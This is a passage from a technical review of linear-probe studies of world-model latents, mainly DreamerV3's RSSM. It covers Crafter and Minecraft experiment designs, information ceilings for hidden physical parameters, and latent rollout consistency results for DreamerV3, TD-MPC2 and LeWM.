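- Blocks out of view. These include blocks behind the player and blocks that the player passed earlier. Blocks that the player has never seen provide a baseline.
- Time. The sky shows the time of day above ground, but a player in a mine has to keep track of it. An episode can last 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes.

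The true values are available in principle. MineDojo is a Minecraft simulator built for research, and its documentation page *obs space* lists the surrounding blocks and the player's location, vital levels and inventory among the simulator's observations. DreamerV3 trained in a different version of the game, so a researcher would have to retrain it in MineDojo or record the same values in the original set-up. In either case, the values would have to be kept out of the agent's encoder.

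Results for DreamerV3 may not apply to its successor. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaces the RSSM with a transformer and so has no $h_t$ and $z_t$ to compare. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone, and its only inputs are high-resolution images. Minecraft normally shows only nine inventory slots, and the player must open a menu to see the rest. An inventory probe would be more informative for Dreamer 4 than for DreamerV3 because it could test whether the model retains information about items that are not on screen.

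### A sound Crafter experiment

Crafter is the better place to start, because it runs quickly and its code exposes every variable. The most important change from the study by Nonaka and colleagues is to run the frozen model through every step of whole episodes. At each step, the researcher would record $h_t$, the sample $z_t$, the class probabilities behind it and the simulator state. The probes should read $h_t$, $z_t$ and both together. They should also read $h_{t+1}$ paired with the state at time $t$, because $h_t$ is computed before the current image enters the model.

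When the data is split by episode, the number of episodes matters more than the number of frames, because each episode contributes only one world. The trained agent could cover more of the map if some of its actions were random. Testing several independently trained agents would show whether the results depend on chance in training.

Every variable needs an image-only baseline and an untrained RSSM for comparison. Running the trained model with its state reset before every image would also be useful. If the position score for $h_t$ is high in the normal run but zero with the resets, that would largely confirm the explanation for the earlier result.

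| Variable | Visible in the image? | Where to expect it | Specific control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and vital levels | Yes | Full latent | Open-loop rollout through a crafting action |
| Player's coordinates | Only near the edge | $h_t$ | Frames without the grey edge; a probe on the actions alone |
| Time of day | Mostly | Full latent | Separate morning from evening at equal brightness |
| Number of days passed | No | $h_t$, if anywhere | Compare frames from the same time of day |
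| Hunger, thirst and fatigue counters | No | $h_t$ | Frames long after the start of the episode |
| Achievements so far | Partly | $h_t$ | A probe on the elapsed time and the current image |
| Terrain seen earlier | No | $h_t$ | Unseen terrain at the same distance |
| Creatures out of view | No | $h_t$, fading over time | Best possible guess from the last sighting |
| Terrain never seen | No | Nowhere | Should match a guess from nearby terrain |

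The probe on the actions alone would show how well the coordinates can be predicted by counting moves, without knowing which ones failed. If a probe on $h_t$ does no better, the latent may still encode position relative to landmarks. The researcher could check this by predicting the displacement over the last 50 steps, or the direction to the nearest lake the player has seen.

The hunger counter is one of the cleanest tests of memory, because a single image reveals almost nothing about it, while the past determines it exactly. But the training loss rewards counting only weakly. Without counting, the model can only give a drop in the food level a 1 in 26 chance at each step, so each drop adds $\ln 26 \approx 3.3$ nats of KL. Each KL term has a floor of 1 nat, so counting reduces the term that trains the forecast by at most 2.3 nats every 26 steps. A negative result would suggest that a reduction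 this small is not enough to make the model store a variable. The counter jumps from 25 back to 0, so the probe should predict the sine and cosine of its phase, as with an angle.

The achievements should be easier to find. Drinking earns a reward of 1 the first time and, apart from any effect on health, nothing after that, so a model whose latent state doesn't record the first drink will keep mispredicting the reward. The image doesn't show whether the player has ever drunk, defeated a zombie or woken from sleep. Tools are less useful for this test because they stay in the inventory permanently. Achievements also accumulate over time, so a probe could do fairly well just by estimating how long the episode has lasted. The table therefore lists elapsed time as a control.

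A cow near the player takes a step in a random direction about half the time. If nothing blocks it, its position along each axis has a standard deviation of about 3 cells after 40 steps out of view. Even a perfect memory of past observations can't reduce this uncertainty, so researchers should compare the probe's error with that figure rather than with zero.

The last row of the table is a check on the experiment. If a probe predicts unseen terrain better than the best guess from the cells the player has seen, the same world probably appears in both the training and test sets.

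## 2023 to 2026: physical parameters and other quantities the camera never shows

Some quantities never appear in an image but change how things move. If gravity is 10 per cent stronger, a falling ball drops 12 centimetres further in half a second, which a camera can easily pick up. Within one control step of 0.02 seconds, the difference is a fifth of a millimetre, so a model has to combine many frames to estimate gravity. Other quantities leave no trace in anything the agent receives, such as an opponent's hidden card before the opponent has acted on it. A probe's failure to find a quantity can therefore count against the model only if that quantity affects what the agent receives, as gravity does.

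### The best score a probe can reach

Let $\theta$ be the hidden quantity, which the simulator draws afresh for each episode, and let $H_t = (x_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, x_t)$ be the history of images and actions. The RSSM computes its latent $u_t$ from $H_t$ and from random numbers that have nothing to do with $\theta$. Given the history, the latent therefore adds no information:

$$p(\theta \mid H_t, u_t) = p(\theta \mid H_t)$$

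No probe can have a lower mean squared error than the best guess from the history, so on average

$$R^2 \le 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid H_t)]}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}$$

If $\theta$ leaves no trace, any given history is equally likely under every value of $\theta$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta \mid H_t) = \frac{p(H_t \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(H_t)} = p(\theta)$$

The best guess is then the overall mean, and the highest possible $R^2$ is 0.

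For a card game, accuracy is the more natural measure. Suppose the deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings, and the agent holds a king. The opponent has a jack or a queen with probability 0.4 each and a king with probability 0.2, so at this point no probe can be right more than 40 per cent of the time. Now suppose the opponent always raises with a king, raises half the time with a queen and never raises with a jack. A raise (probability 0.4) leaves a queen and a king equally likely. If there is no raise (probability 0.6), the card is a jack with probability 2/3. The best possible accuracy is

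$$0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.6$$

A probe with 60 per cent accuracy has recovered all the available information, so 90 per cent accuracy means that information has leaked. It could have leaked through the actions if the controller that recorded the data had access to $\theta$.

The ceiling also depends on what the agent does. An ideal pendulum's mass does not affect how it swings freely, so the mass can be measured only when the motor pushes.

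Researchers can't calculate the ceiling exactly in most simulators, but they can train a separate network to predict $\theta$ from the raw history, as Memory Maze did with its supervised oracle. If this network does well and the probe on the latent does badly, the probe's poor result is not due to a lack of information from the sensors.

### Gravity, pole length and mass in Dreamer agents

In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) tested whether DreamerV3 can cope with physics outside its training range. They varied gravity and pole length in CartPole, and gravity and actuator strength in the walker task, drawing 100 training values for each parameter. One agent trained only on the default value. A second trained on all 100 values without receiving them as input, so it had to infer them. A third received the value alongside each observation. The fourth, called the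 contextual RSSM, passed the value directly to its recurrent network, decoder, actor and critic.

The table gives scores for agents that learn from images and were tested outside the training range. A score of 0 matches a random agent, and 1 matches an expert that trained on the nearest available value.

| Agent | CartPole, gravity | CartPole, pole length | Walker, gravity | Walker, actuator strength |
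|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default value only | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Varied, value hidden | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Value as an observation | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Contextual RSSM | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

These scores don't measure how well the latent encodes the parameters. In CartPole, even the agent trained at a single gravity scores 0.94 at others, so the task barely requires an estimate of gravity. In the walker task, giving the agent the true gravity hardly helps. The latent may already contain a good estimate, or the actor may be unable to use the value outside its training range. The largest differences are for pole length, which is visible in the image.

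Prasanna and colleagues also decoded images of poles that were shorter or longer than any in training. For the agent that received the length as an observation, the decoder instead drew the shortest or longest pole in the training range. They attribute this to the discrete latent, which has to encode the length in this agent. The contextual RSSM's images came closer to the true length, but its decoder receives the length directly, so they are weak evidence of what the latent holds.

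Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025) made a more direct measurement in *PrivilegedDreamer*. They gave DreamerV2 the simulator's state readings instead of images, varied friction, mass or motor strength between episodes, and added a head that predicts the hidden parameter from $h_t$ and $z_t$. As with the probe loss in Memory Maze, the head's gradient trains the RSSM to encode the parameter. Even so, the head's estimates settled on wrong values in the pendulum task (hidden mass) and the point-mass task (hidden motor strengths). When the actor and critic also received the estimate, the estimate still took more than 500 steps to settle in the point-mass task.

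The full PrivilegedDreamer adds a separate LSTM that estimates the parameter from the readings and actions and passes the estimate to the RSSM. Its estimates came within 5 per cent of the true value after a few steps, so the readings contained enough information, and the RSSM with the extra head failed to extract it. Each version collected its own data, though, so part of the gap could be due to a better agent moving in ways that revealed more about the parameter. A frozen probe might do somewhat better than the head, which had to keep adjusting to a changing latent. But an ordinary DreamerV2 has no training signal for the parameter, so I expect its latent to hold less information about it.

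| Version | Pendulum | Sorting | Point mass | Mean of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 289 | 168 | 488 | 473 |
| With parameter head | 260 | 88 | 481 | 442 |
| With head, estimate given to actor and critic | 330 | 181 | 493 | 473 |
| PrivilegedDreamer | 563 | 555 | 670 | 669 |

The gain is largest in the sorting task, where a robot arm must move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right, so the reward depends on the hidden mass. Because each version has only three training runs, the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

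### Recoverable from the sensors but missing from the readout

In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) systematically ran the comparison with a separate network, although not on an RSSM. They used joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the embedding of a future frame instead of its pixels. In their PokeWorld simulator, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and contact stiffness. Each parameter affects a different part of the motion. Drag slows a gliding object at a rate that doesn't depend on its mass, and mass determines how much a push changes its speed. Stiffness mainly affects the height and duration of the force peak on contact, so it is almost invisible to a camera.

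A GRU trained on the raw sensor data gave the reference score for each parameter. Tan and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the frozen models, with these $R^2$ values on windows that include contact:

| Inputs | Prediction targets besides embeddings | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | none | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | none | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
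| Images | touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The probe can't read stiffness from the model in the second row, even though that model receives the full touch signal. The model in the third row scores 0.43 without receiving touch as an input, because it has to predict touch. Tan and colleagues explain that representing a parameter lowers the training loss only if the parameter changes the expected value of something the model predicts, and stiffness hardly changes the future images. Dreamer normally reconstructs everything it receives, so adding a touch sensor to a Dreamer agent would also make touch a reconstruction target.

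The result was even clearer on recordings from real robots. A linear probe read the current force from an untrained network that received force readings with an $R^2$ of 0.91. The $R^2$ fell to −0.16 after the network was trained on visual targets alone, but was 0.88 when the training targets included force.

How well a linear probe recovers drag can be a misleading measure of how well the model uses it. On the contact windows, the probe recovers at most about a third of what the GRU does. On free glides, where the GRU recovers drag almost perfectly, the probe does much better but still falls well short. Yet the model's predicted glide distances decrease with drag at almost exactly the right rate (1.04 times the true dependence), so the model must use information about drag that the probe can't fully extract. In another version, trained with extra targets that make each parameter easy to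 read, the probe recovers drag almost perfectly, but the model wrongly predicts that objects with more drag will glide further.

### Heating wax with an ordinary camera

A colour camera doesn't measure temperature but does show some of its effects, so temperature falls between gravity and the hidden card in how much the camera reveals. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with the task of lifting the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. They trained Dreamer world models on 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control, using either a colour camera alone or both colour and infrared cameras.

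To measure what an image reveals, they used mutual information between the image $X$ and the safety label $Y$ (safe or unsafe). They fitted a linear probe $Q$ to the encoded image and computed

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} \;\ge\; \frac{H(Y) - \mathbb{E}[-\ln Q(Y \mid X)]}{H(Y)}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the image arrives. The right-hand side is 0 if the probe does no better than quoting the overall share of unsafe frames, and 1 if it is always certain and correct. Unlike accuracy, this measure gives no credit for always choosing the more common label.

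| Encoded input | Share of label information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |

The infrared score is high partly because Kim and colleagues take the labels from the infrared image, marking a frame unsafe when the wax exceeds a set brightness. The colour score is above zero, probably because melting wax is visible. A probe on the whole latent state might score higher on colour, since this one reads a single encoded image and not the recurrent state $h_t$. That state could store how long the pan has been on the hotplate, which is also evidence about its temperature. The test set has only about four recordings.

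Kim and colleagues then used each world model to train a safety filter, a controller that takes over when it predicts danger. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter lifted it in 3 of 20. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent, in which case a filter must treat them alike.

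The second task is closer to the hidden card. A robot tilts an opaque bottle that is either full of rice or empty, and half of the training recordings use an empty bottle. The colour camera shows a spill once it has happened, but not whether one is coming. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the colour-only model (built on pretrained image features, not an RSSM) predicted a spill probability below 20 per cent. If a tilt would certainly empty a full bottle and nothing shows whether the bottle is full, the best forecast is 50 per cent, because half of the training bottles were empty. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from the model and not the camera, although a tilt that is less certain to spill would justify a lower forecast.

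### Extra signals during training only

A robot may have to work without an infrared camera even if the laboratory has one. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a third wax model whose encoder receives only colour images but whose decoder must reconstruct both colour and infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The information measure was 0.15, no better than before, as expected with only colour images as input. The filter acted earlier than the one with infrared input, and at much more variable temperatures. Kim and colleagues conclude that the robot had learned how to intervene but not when.

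The robot trials are much better evidence than the reported rise in F1 score, from 0.899 to 0.943, for forecasts 16 steps ahead. About 90 per cent of the outcomes were safe and, judging by the published rates, "safe" is the positive class, so always forecasting "safe" would score about 0.947.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, give the general form of this method. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent receives only part of the state.) In their Informed Dreamer, the encoder receives the ordinary observation $x_t$, while the decoder predicts richer training information $i_t$, which can be the whole simulator state:

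$$-\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad -\ln p(i_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The agent needs $i_t$ only for training the decoder, so it can run without $i_t$ afterwards. Lambrechts and colleagues prove that a recurrent summary of the history is sufficient for optimal control if it predicts the next reward and the next $i_t$ as well as the full history does. They expect faster learning because $i_t$ contains at least as much information about the state as $x_t$. In their experiments, the method helped in many environments and hurt in some.

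The bound explains one way Informed Dreamer can fail. If $i_t$ includes a variable $\theta$ that the agent can't infer from its history $H_t$, the decoder can at best output the mean of $\theta$ given that history. With a unit-variance Gaussian decoder, this leaves a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid H_t)$ nats that no latent can remove. Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024), in *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, found that Informed Dreamer tends to do badly on such tasks, including one in which a robot arm has to pick up a block without a camera. They attribute this to forcing the model to predict extra signals that the agent's sensors don't reveal.

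The Scaffolder agent trains two DreamerV3 world models, one on the sensors available after training and one that also receives extra sensors available only during training. The agent trains inside the second model, but its actions depend only on latents from the first. At each imagined step, a decoder predicts the readings of the first model's sensors, and the first model uses them to update its latent. The extra sensors also improve the critic, the exploration and the training targets for the first model's latent.

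On ten simulated robot tasks, Scaffolder closed 79 per cent of the gap between a DreamerV3 agent with the limited sensors and one that always has the extra sensors. Removing one component at a time showed that the most important component depended on the task. Reconstructing the extra signals mattered most when a robot hand had to rotate a cube using camera images, because the images largely reveal the cube's orientation. In the blind picking task, where the block's position is unavailable at first, exploration by an agent with a camera mattered most.

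Hu and colleagues measure task scores and the accuracy of return estimates, but not what the latent contains. A probe would be especially informative in the blind picking task, because Scaffolder learns to sweep the arm in a spiral until it touches the block. Before contact, all a good latent could encode about the block's position is which parts of the table the arm has already searched. After contact, it could encode the position itself, so the agent's own actions would raise the best score a probe could reach during the episode.

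## 2026: positions are read well, velocities less well, and rollouts drift

A single image doesn't show velocity, but a few successive images do, so a good latent state should contain it. In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured how accurately three current world models encode positions and velocities, and how well each model predicts its own future latents. Their study includes numerical errors, a control and several training runs per model, all of which PlaNet's early diagnostic lacked.

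### Seventy-two models

The study compared DreamerV3 with two models that have neither an RSSM nor an image decoder. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards and plans in its latent space. LeWM (LeWorldModel) is a JEPA that learns from recorded episodes without rewards. Each model learned three Control Suite tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart (CartPole), and reaching for a target with a two-joint arm (Reacher). One version of each model received images and another received the simulator state. Training every combination with four seeds produced 72 models.

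Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the 1,000 random-action episodes described earlier, each 100 steps long, as probe data and split the data by episode. They fitted separate linear and MLP probes for each simulator variable. For DreamerV3, the probe's input was $h_t$ (512 units in the implementation they used) joined with the 1,024 class probabilities behind $z_t$. They used the same shuffled-target control for every model, an MLP that receives the true state but trains on shuffled labels.

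Across the models, the probe's error is mostly 0 to 7 per cent of the control's for positions and 3 to 22 per cent for velocities. These percentages compare mean absolute errors, which makes them look worse than the equivalent $R^2$. If a probe's errors have the same shape of distribution as the variable itself, an error ratio of $\epsilon$ corresponds to

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \epsilon^2$$

so 7 per cent is an $R^2$ of about 0.995 and 22 per cent is about 0.95. Velocities are harder to read than positions, but even the worst of these scores would look excellent next to the maze or Crafter results.

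### A third of a pixel per step

Suppose the 64 pixels across an image span 4 metres, so each pixel covers 6.25 centimetres. A cart moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 centimetres in a control step of 0.02 seconds, about a third of a pixel, so two successive images are almost identical.

Shading at the cart's edges might still let an encoder locate the cart to within a tenth of a pixel, or about 0.6 centimetres. A velocity estimate from two images would then have a typical error of

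$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.625\ \text{cm}}{0.02\ \text{s}} \approx 44\ \text{cm/s}$$

which is nearly half the true speed. Fitting a straight line through more images helps a lot. If the position errors are independent, the typical error falls to 22 centimetres per second with three images and 3.4 with ten. But ten images span 0.18 seconds, and the motor can change the cart's speed in that time, so the model also has to take the actions into account.

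DreamerV3's recurrent state can combine any number of images in this way, whereas the image versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM receive only three. DreamerV3 seems to gain little from its longer memory, since the velocity errors on CartPole are similar, at 9.5 per cent for DreamerV3, 11.5 for TD-MPC2 and 10.2 for LeWM.

The training loss may explain why velocities are read less well than positions. A velocity error of 0.1 metres per second moves the predicted cart by 2 millimetres in one step, or 3 per cent of a pixel. DreamerV3's KL term compares each forecast only with the next posterior, so an error of this size adds very little to the loss. Over 30 steps, the same velocity error moves the predicted cart by 6 centimetres, or about one pixel. Accurate velocities matter most for predictions much further ahead than the ones DreamerV3 trains on.

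### Faithful models and latent rollout consistency

A probe on latents inferred from images tests what the encoder and the recurrent network have extracted. It doesn't test whether the model can predict what happens next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if its latents follow the environment's own dynamics. Write $r(s)$ for the latent that the model infers when the simulator is in state $s$, and $\hat{f}$ for the model's one-step prediction. With $F$ as the simulator's true step, a faithful model meets two conditions:

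1. It preserves the state. Different simulator states have different latents, so $r$ is invertible.
2. Its dynamics are consistent. Predicting in latent space gives the same result as letting the simulator take a step and then encoding the new state:

$$\hat{f}(r(s), a) = r(F(s, a))$$

An RSSM can meet the second condition only approximately, because its latent also depends on the history and on random samples.

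Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures the second condition without using the simulator state at all. The researcher starts one open-loop rollout in each test episode $e$, feeds in the recorded actions for $H$ steps, and compares the predicted latent $\hat{u}_{e,H}$ with the latent $u_{e,H}$ that the model infers from the real observations. The published formula computes an $R^2$ for every latent coordinate $j$ and averages them, weighted by each coordinate's variance. This simplifies to

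$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \sum_e \big(u^{(j)}_{e,H} - \hat{u}^{(j)}_{e,H}\big)^2}{\sum_j \sum_e \big(u^{(j)}_{e,H} - \bar{u}^{(j)}_{H}\big)^2}$$

where $\bar{u}_H$ is the mean latent over all episodes at that step. A score of 1 (or 100 per cent) is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than predicting the mean latent.

A probe can decode the state perfectly even when the model's rollouts fail. Suppose a latent holds the cart's exact position and velocity, but the learned dynamics multiply the velocity by 1.05 at every step. While images keep arriving, each one corrects the latent, and the probe recovers both variables perfectly. Without images, the predicted speed of a cart that starts at 1 metre per second grows to 4.3 metres per second after 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. If nothing pushes the real cart, it moves 0.6 metres in that time, while the model predicts 1.3 metres.

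Conversely, a latent that encodes only the colour of the pole would be perfectly predictable and have an excellent LRC, but it would contain no information about the motion, so a researcher needs both measurements.

### DreamerV3 on CartPole

The table gives the CartPole results, with velocity error as a percentage of the control's error. In the rows marked "with velocity", the encoder also received the true velocities of the cart and pole.

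| Model | Input | LRC at 10 steps (%) | Velocity error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | State | 95.2 | 2.28 |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8 | 9.51 |
| DreamerV3 | Images, with velocity | 37.9 | 8.06 |
| TD-MPC2 | State | 97.4 | 1.18 |
| TD-MPC2 | 3 images | 29.6 | 11.45 |
| TD-MPC2 | 3 images, with velocity | 80.8 | 1.90 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1 image | 27.7 | 130.61 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1 image, with velocity | 79.5 | 1.81 |
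| LeWM | State | 100.0 | 0.73 |
| LeWM | 3 images | 96.7 | 10.16 |
| LeWM | 3 images, with velocity | 99.6 | 1.29 |
| LeWM | 1 image | 79.4 | 130.39 |
| LeWM | 1 image, with velocity | 99.3 | 1.28 |

DreamerV3 predicts its own latents well for 10 steps when its input is the state, and its LRC is still 81.9 per cent after 30 steps. When its input is images, it has lost more than a third of the latent's variance after 10 steps.

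The rows with one image serve as a check on the probes. A single frame contains no velocity, and the velocity error rises to about 130 per cent, as expected. It probably exceeds 100 per cent because of overfitting, since these probes have hundreds of inputs and the control has only five. The same rows also show a weakness of LRC, which penalises only errors in what the latent contains. LeWM still scores 79.4 per cent with one image, although its latent contains no usable velocity.

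Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the models the velocities to test whether their absence explains the poor rollouts. The models received them only while encoding observations and had to update them themselves during a rollout. For TD-MPC2 and LeWM, the velocity error fell below 2 per cent and LRC rose. For DreamerV3, the error barely changed, LRC fell by 26 points, and the agent's reward also fell. The paper describes this as "no effect", but its table shows the drop in LRC.

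Their tentative explanation is a mismatch inside the RSSM. The posterior receives the velocity but the prior does not, so the latents inferred from observations may contain information that the rollout fails to reproduce. This can't be the full explanation, because the version trained on the simulator state also receives its velocities only through the posterior, and its LRC is 95.2 per cent. The previous sample of $z_t$ also feeds into $h_t$, so the prior can use a velocity from one step earlier.

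A more likely cause is that training did little to make DreamerV3 store the velocity. In the state version, the decoder has to reconstruct the velocities. The description of the modified version mentions velocity only as an input. If the decoder still reconstructs only images, encoding velocity more accurately adds to the KL term and barely improves the reconstruction of the current image. TD-MPC2 and LeWM have no such KL penalty. Similarly, in the PokeWorld experiments, touch readings improved the latent only when the model had to predict them. A simple test would be to add the two velocities to DreamerV3's decoder targets and see whether the probe error falls to the 2 per cent of the state version.

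Images pose another difficulty besides missing velocities. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained the models on CartPole states scrambled by the kind of invertible nonlinear function described earlier, with up to three layers. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer but failed with two. Its position error was about 0.5 per cent with one layer and over 1.5 per cent with two. From images, the error was slightly above 1 per cent, and LeWM failed there too. A model can therefore fail the task completely even when its error in reading the position is small.

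### Testing the result

According to the abstract, none of the studied models solves its task by modelling the environment faithfully. This is too strong for models trained on the state. LeWM trained on the state has an LRC of 99.9 per cent at 30 steps and scores 757 out of 1,000 on CartPole, above the paper's threshold of 700 for highlighting a success, although its planner used a decoder trained on true states to judge each plan. The claim is much better supported for models trained on images, and the discussion section contains the more careful point that good control does not imply an accurate model.

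The simplicity of the tasks strengthens the negative result. CartPole is deterministic and has five state variables, so drift there is hard to attribute to the difficulty of the task. But the results are less informative about Crafter or Minecraft, where much of the state is hidden and the main problem may be memory, not velocity.

The study also does not show which part of the latent holds the velocity, because every DreamerV3 probe received $h_t$ and $z_t$ together. One would expect it in $h_t$, which combines past images, but the encoder takes $h_t$ as an input and could copy the velocity into $z_t$. The probes also received class probabilities rather than the samples that the recurrent network receives, so the velocity available to the rest of the agent may be less precise than 9.5 per cent suggests.

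Random actions make a good test set for probes because they cover many states, but they put DreamerV3 at a disadvantage in the rollout test. DreamerV3 trained on episodes it collected itself, while half of LeWM's training episodes came from random actions of the kind used in the test. Such a difference can have a large effect. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, tested two copies of LeWM on the same Reacher episodes. One second ahead, the copy trained on similar data had an LRC of 95.2 per cent, and the copy trained on LeWM's original dataset had an LRC of 0. DreamerV3 from state also trained on episodes it collected itself and still did well, so the mismatch between training and test data can't explain the whole gap between DreamerV3 from state and DreamerV3 from images, but unfamiliar images may be harder to handle than unfamiliar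 numbers.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start each rollout at the beginning of an episode. If DreamerV3 has received only one or two images by then, its velocity estimate will be worse than the whole-episode average that the probe error measures. The effect on the rollouts may be small, since the episodes begin at low speeds. Starting some rollouts from the middle of an episode would show how much the starting point matters.

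DreamerV3's rollouts are also random, because every step samples a new $z_t$ from the prior. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore ran 500 rollouts from the same starting latent and averaged the predictions before computing LRC. If anything, averaging helps DreamerV3. Suppose the model's uncertainty is correctly calibrated and it cannot predict a share $v$ of the latent's variance. The average of many rollouts then has an LRC of $1 - v$, but a single rollout has $1 - 2v$, because its random deviation adds to the error. By this estimate, an averaged score of 63.8 per cent would correspond to only about 28 per cent for a single rollout, which is what Dreamer's actor trains on.

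Averaging has a drawback, because the mean of 500 latents may be a vector that the model never produces, just as averaging images of a ball in many possible positions gives a blur. The target latents also contain sampling noise that no forecast could predict. This noise must be small in the version trained on the state, where all causes together lower LRC by less than 5 points at 10 steps, but it could be larger with images.

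### One second ahead

Schmidt and colleagues extended the measurements to one second, which is 50 steps on CartPole and 25 on the pendulum. They also added two measures, equivariance accuracy (EQA) and consistency. EQA is the share of cases in which the predicted latent lies closer to the true future latent than to any of 512 random alternatives, so guessing would score about 0.2 per cent. Consistency is the $R^2$ with which a linear map predicts one training run's latents from another's. The first three columns of the table are percentages averaged over the three tasks, and the last three are rewards out of 1,000.

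| Model (image input) | LRC, 1 s | EQA, 1 s | Consistency | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 43.4 | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 87.5 | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0 | 1.7 | 99.5 | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec (contrastive version) | 97.7 | 70.7 | 95.5 | 826 | 895 | 232 |

DreamerV3 does better on EQA than on LRC. In just over half of cases, its prediction one second ahead can still pick out the right future from more than 500 candidates. Its rollouts drift but remain related to what happens. Schmidt and colleagues also report that the latent predictions of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are poor except on Reacher, where the arm moves little unless the motors drive it.

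A linear map from one DreamerV3 run's latents explains less than half of the variance in another run's latents, so the direction that encodes a cart's speed in one run probably encodes something else in the next. Because of this low consistency, a researcher has to fit new probes for every run. The runs could still encode the same variables, since two categorical latents could encode the same position through quite different patterns of classes, and no linear map would align them.

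World2vec is a small model (about 300,000 parameters, compared with 17 million for DreamerV3) that learns from recorded images and actions without rewards. The main differences from LeWM are that its dynamics network outputs the latent's rate of change instead of the next latent, and that its loss covers rollouts of 10 to 40 steps instead of one. On CartPole, in the version with LeWM's regulariser, LRC one second ahead rises from 0 with single-step training to 86.4 per cent with 20 steps.

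This supports the idea that single-step training leaves velocities too imprecise for long rollouts, although world2vec isn't an RSSM. Latent overshooting, which Hafner and colleagues dropped from PlaNet, also trained the model on longer forecasts, so it may have improved the rollouts even though it didn't improve the scores.

Better rollouts do not guarantee good control or a good readout. World2vec predicts CartPole far better than DreamerV3 predicts its average task, but its reward is 232, compared with 899 for DreamerV3. The comparison of rewards is loose, because world2vec plans towards a target image while DreamerV3 trains an actor on rewards. In the version with LeWM's regulariser, the latent is easy to predict, with an LRC of 88.9 per cent, but an MLP probe recovers the CartPole state from it with an $R^2$ of only 0.39.

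DreamerV3 can do well even though its rollouts drift, because it receives a new image at every control step. Each image corrects the latent before the error builds up, so the actor never relies on a long rollout when it acts. The actor does rely on imagined sequences during training, but a rough forecast may be enough to show which of two actions earns more reward.

A 2025 experiment suggests that better encoding and less drift can go together. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained an LSTM world model on Flappy Bird, with distance readings as its only observations. When the training loss included the error of a linear probe for the bird's height, velocity and rotation, the model's next-step predictions improved by about as much as when its size was doubled. Its open-loop predictions also drifted less while the bird flew between pipes,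 though not while it passed through them. The gradient from the probe loss reached the world model, as it did in Memory Maze, but this network was not an RSSM.

### PlaNet's conclusion, seven years later

Hafner and colleagues concluded from PlaNet's diagnostics that the latent holds most of the information about the underlying system, and that the model predicts that information accurately beyond its planning horizon. The 2026 results confirm the first conclusion for DreamerV3 on similar tasks. They raise doubts about the second, but the two studies differ in ways that could allow both to be right.

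The length of a step is one such difference. PlaNet repeats each CartPole action eight times, so if a simulator step lasts 0.01 seconds, PlaNet's images are 0.08 seconds apart. The cart in the earlier example then moves 1.3 pixels between images instead of a third of a pixel, which makes its velocity much easier to estimate. Longer steps also mean fewer predictions per second, so errors have fewer chances to build up. Schmidt and colleagues trained a single-step contrastive model on Reacher at 25 and at 8.3 images per second, with the same latent size. Its LRC one second ahead was 38.4 per cent at the higher rate and 84.7 per cent at the lower.

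The readouts also differ, since PlaNet's diagnostic networks predicted the simulator's positions and velocities, while LRC compares whole latents. A rollout could move to a different region of latent space but keep the cart's position readable. LRC would then fall, but a position probe would still succeed. If PlaNet's networks were trained on open-loop latents, they could also have learned to correct for a regular drift.

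Applying the 2026 probes to DreamerV3's open-loop latents would resolve most of this. A researcher would fit the probes on ordinary latents, freeze them, and plot the position error in centimetres and the velocity error in metres per second at every step of the rollout. Repeating the test with action repeats of two and eight would show how much the length of a step contributes to the error.

### Whether the model uses the decoded state

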